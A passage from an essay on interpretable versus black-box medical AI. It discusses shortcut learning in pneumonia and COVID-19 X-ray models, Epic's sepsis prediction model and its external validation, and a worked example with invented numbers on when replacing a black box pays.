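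Testing on patients from other hospitals exposed this shortcut. The heat maps helped explain it, but they came from the network that recognised hospitals, not from one that detected pneumonia.

Whether an interpretable model would have prevented the problem depends on its inputs. CURB65 can't use a metal token because tokens aren't among its inputs. A prototype network would take in the same pixels and could learn the same shortcut. Its developers might notice if it matched patients by their tokens, much as Barnett and colleagues noticed that ProtoPNet relied on regions away from the edge of the mass. But if it matched them by some subtle property of one hospital's images, the matching patches could look like ordinary lung.

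### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

The pandemic produced an extreme version of this problem. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources perfectly predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical model of this kind. They took 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites, and images without COVID-19 from the NIH. They also assembled a second collection, with both kinds of image from the same region of Spain.

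DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports that when the network was trained on either of two image collections, its AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same collection. On images from the other collection, its AUC was 0.76 in one case and 0.70 in the other. About half or more of its apparent advantage over guessing disappeared at new hospitals.

The drop was a sign that something was wrong. To find out what, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, or the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources.

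They then edited the images to check. In one pair, they swapped the side marker on a COVID-19 image with the marker on an image without COVID-19. The log-odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

This strongly supports Gastounioti and Kontos's view that explanations help people find faults, at least when researchers can study many images and run experiments. Researchers used the maps to form a hypothesis, then confirmed it with the edits.

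DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing a model on patients from another hospital can miss some shortcuts, because those shortcuts work at both hospitals. The position of the patient, for instance, differed between infected and uninfected people in both collections, so a network could use that difference and still do well on outside patients. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, so even an AUC of 0.76 probably overstated how well the network detected the disease. Anyone who wants to trust a model on test results alone would need tests that deliberately vary such features.

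A simpler model's performance fell just as much at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues built it by fitting a logistic regression to 1,024 features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Nobody could read those features, so this wasn't a fair test of an interpretable model. But it is evidence that a simple final step doesn't by itself prevent such drops, which matters for designs like IAIA-BL and AsymMirai.

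Better data would have helped more. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that the network's design had a limited impact, whereas collecting better data had "a very sizable impact". *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this, reporting shortcuts involving sharpness and contrast in an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays from computer scientists, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

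The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks were research models, and neither team recorded any harm to patients. But shortcuts have also reached products. DeGrave describes a skin cancer system, approved for sale in Europe, that relied partly on the purple ink surgeons use to mark the skin. Investigators who suspected the ink might mislead the system compared its output before and after applying it, and they needed no explanation of the model to do so.

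Some shortcuts are biological, which makes them harder to spot. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples. In one example, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with another abnormality in the tumour's DNA. A model can score well by detecting the combination, then fail for patients with only one of them. Testing the model at another hospital would not reveal this if the two usually occur together there too.

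### A secret sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical records company Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) provided one in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert set at a score of 6, the results were:

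| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Patient developed sepsis and the model raised no alert | 1,709 |
| Model identified sepsis in a patient who had not received antibiotics in time | 183 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged the other 843, but doctors had already treated most of them in time. Staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one whose treatment was late. People who receive that many unhelpful alerts may start to ignore all of them.

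The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but considered its definition of sepsis, which came from billing codes, too imprecise to be useful. Later tests elsewhere were also disappointing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of the studies, the AUC at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

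Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the model as a form of logistic regression, so it was not a deep network. Doctors might have been able to read it, but Epic kept it secret. One of its predictors was antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion.

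Anyone with a list of the inputs could have spotted this fault and asked Epic to remove it. Publication would therefore have helped, which supports Rudin's objection to secret models. But nobody could have learned from the formula that the AUC would be 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at another. That required testing on patients, which also exposed the failure three years after the model's release.

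In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees and is harder to interpret than a regression. Each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

The more complex black box worked better than the simpler one it replaced. The complexity may not have been necessary, though, because Epic also corrected earlier faults and added the local adjustment. An additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues built might have done as well with the same changes, but the researchers didn't test one.

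The new version still raises many false alarms. At a cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. To catch one case that will develop in the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss far more patients than it expected.

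The first version stayed in use after its faults were exposed. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations still had it, while 731 hospitals were using the second version. We don't know how many patients this has harmed. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure either version's effect on deaths, and a missed alert harms a patient only if the alert would have led doctors to act sooner.

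### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a screening programme uses a black box and could replace it with a less accurate interpretable model. Replacement pays when

chance of an undetected failure × harm from the failure > benefit lost through lower accuracy

Both sides have to be in the same units, such as cancers missed per year. The chance should include only failures that the interpretable model would avoid. If both models would learn the same shortcut from the same data, replacing one with the other gains nothing.

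The table applies this to two imaginary programmes. In each, a failure might begin when the hospitals buy new scanners, and the black box would miss 150 extra cancers before anybody noticed.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an undetected failure in a year | 4% | 10% |
| Extra cancers missed if it happens | 150 | 150 |
| Expected cancers missed by keeping the black box | 6 | 15 |
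| Cancers missed because the interpretable model is less accurate | 20 | 5 |
| Better choice | Keep the black box | Replace it |

If both programmes switched, Programme A would miss an average of 14 more cancers a year and Programme B would miss 10 fewer. But in a typical year without a failure, Programme B would do slightly worse than before, so its managers might wrongly conclude that switching was a mistake.

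Monitoring can reverse the answer. If Programme B checked its black box every month and noticed a failure after 40 missed cancers, the expected loss would fall from 15 to 4. That is less than the 5 it would lose by switching to a less accurate interpretable model, so it should keep the black box. This is the strongest form of the argument that testing can replace understanding, but it holds only if the programme does the checks and they detect the failure.

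The chance of an undetected failure is the hardest number to estimate, because researchers can count only the failures they have found. Outside tests exposed failures in the pneumonia, COVID-19 and sepsis models, and people found the asthma problem because they could read a rule. No one has measured how many of the undetected failures interpretable models would avoid.

A programme can still measure the difference in accuracy by running both models on its own past patients, then calculate how high the chance of failure would have to be to justify a switch. For Programme A, this threshold is 20 divided by 150, or about 13% a year. For Programme B, with the original harm of 150 cancers, it is about 3%. If the two models were equally accurate, any chance of failure would justify a switch.
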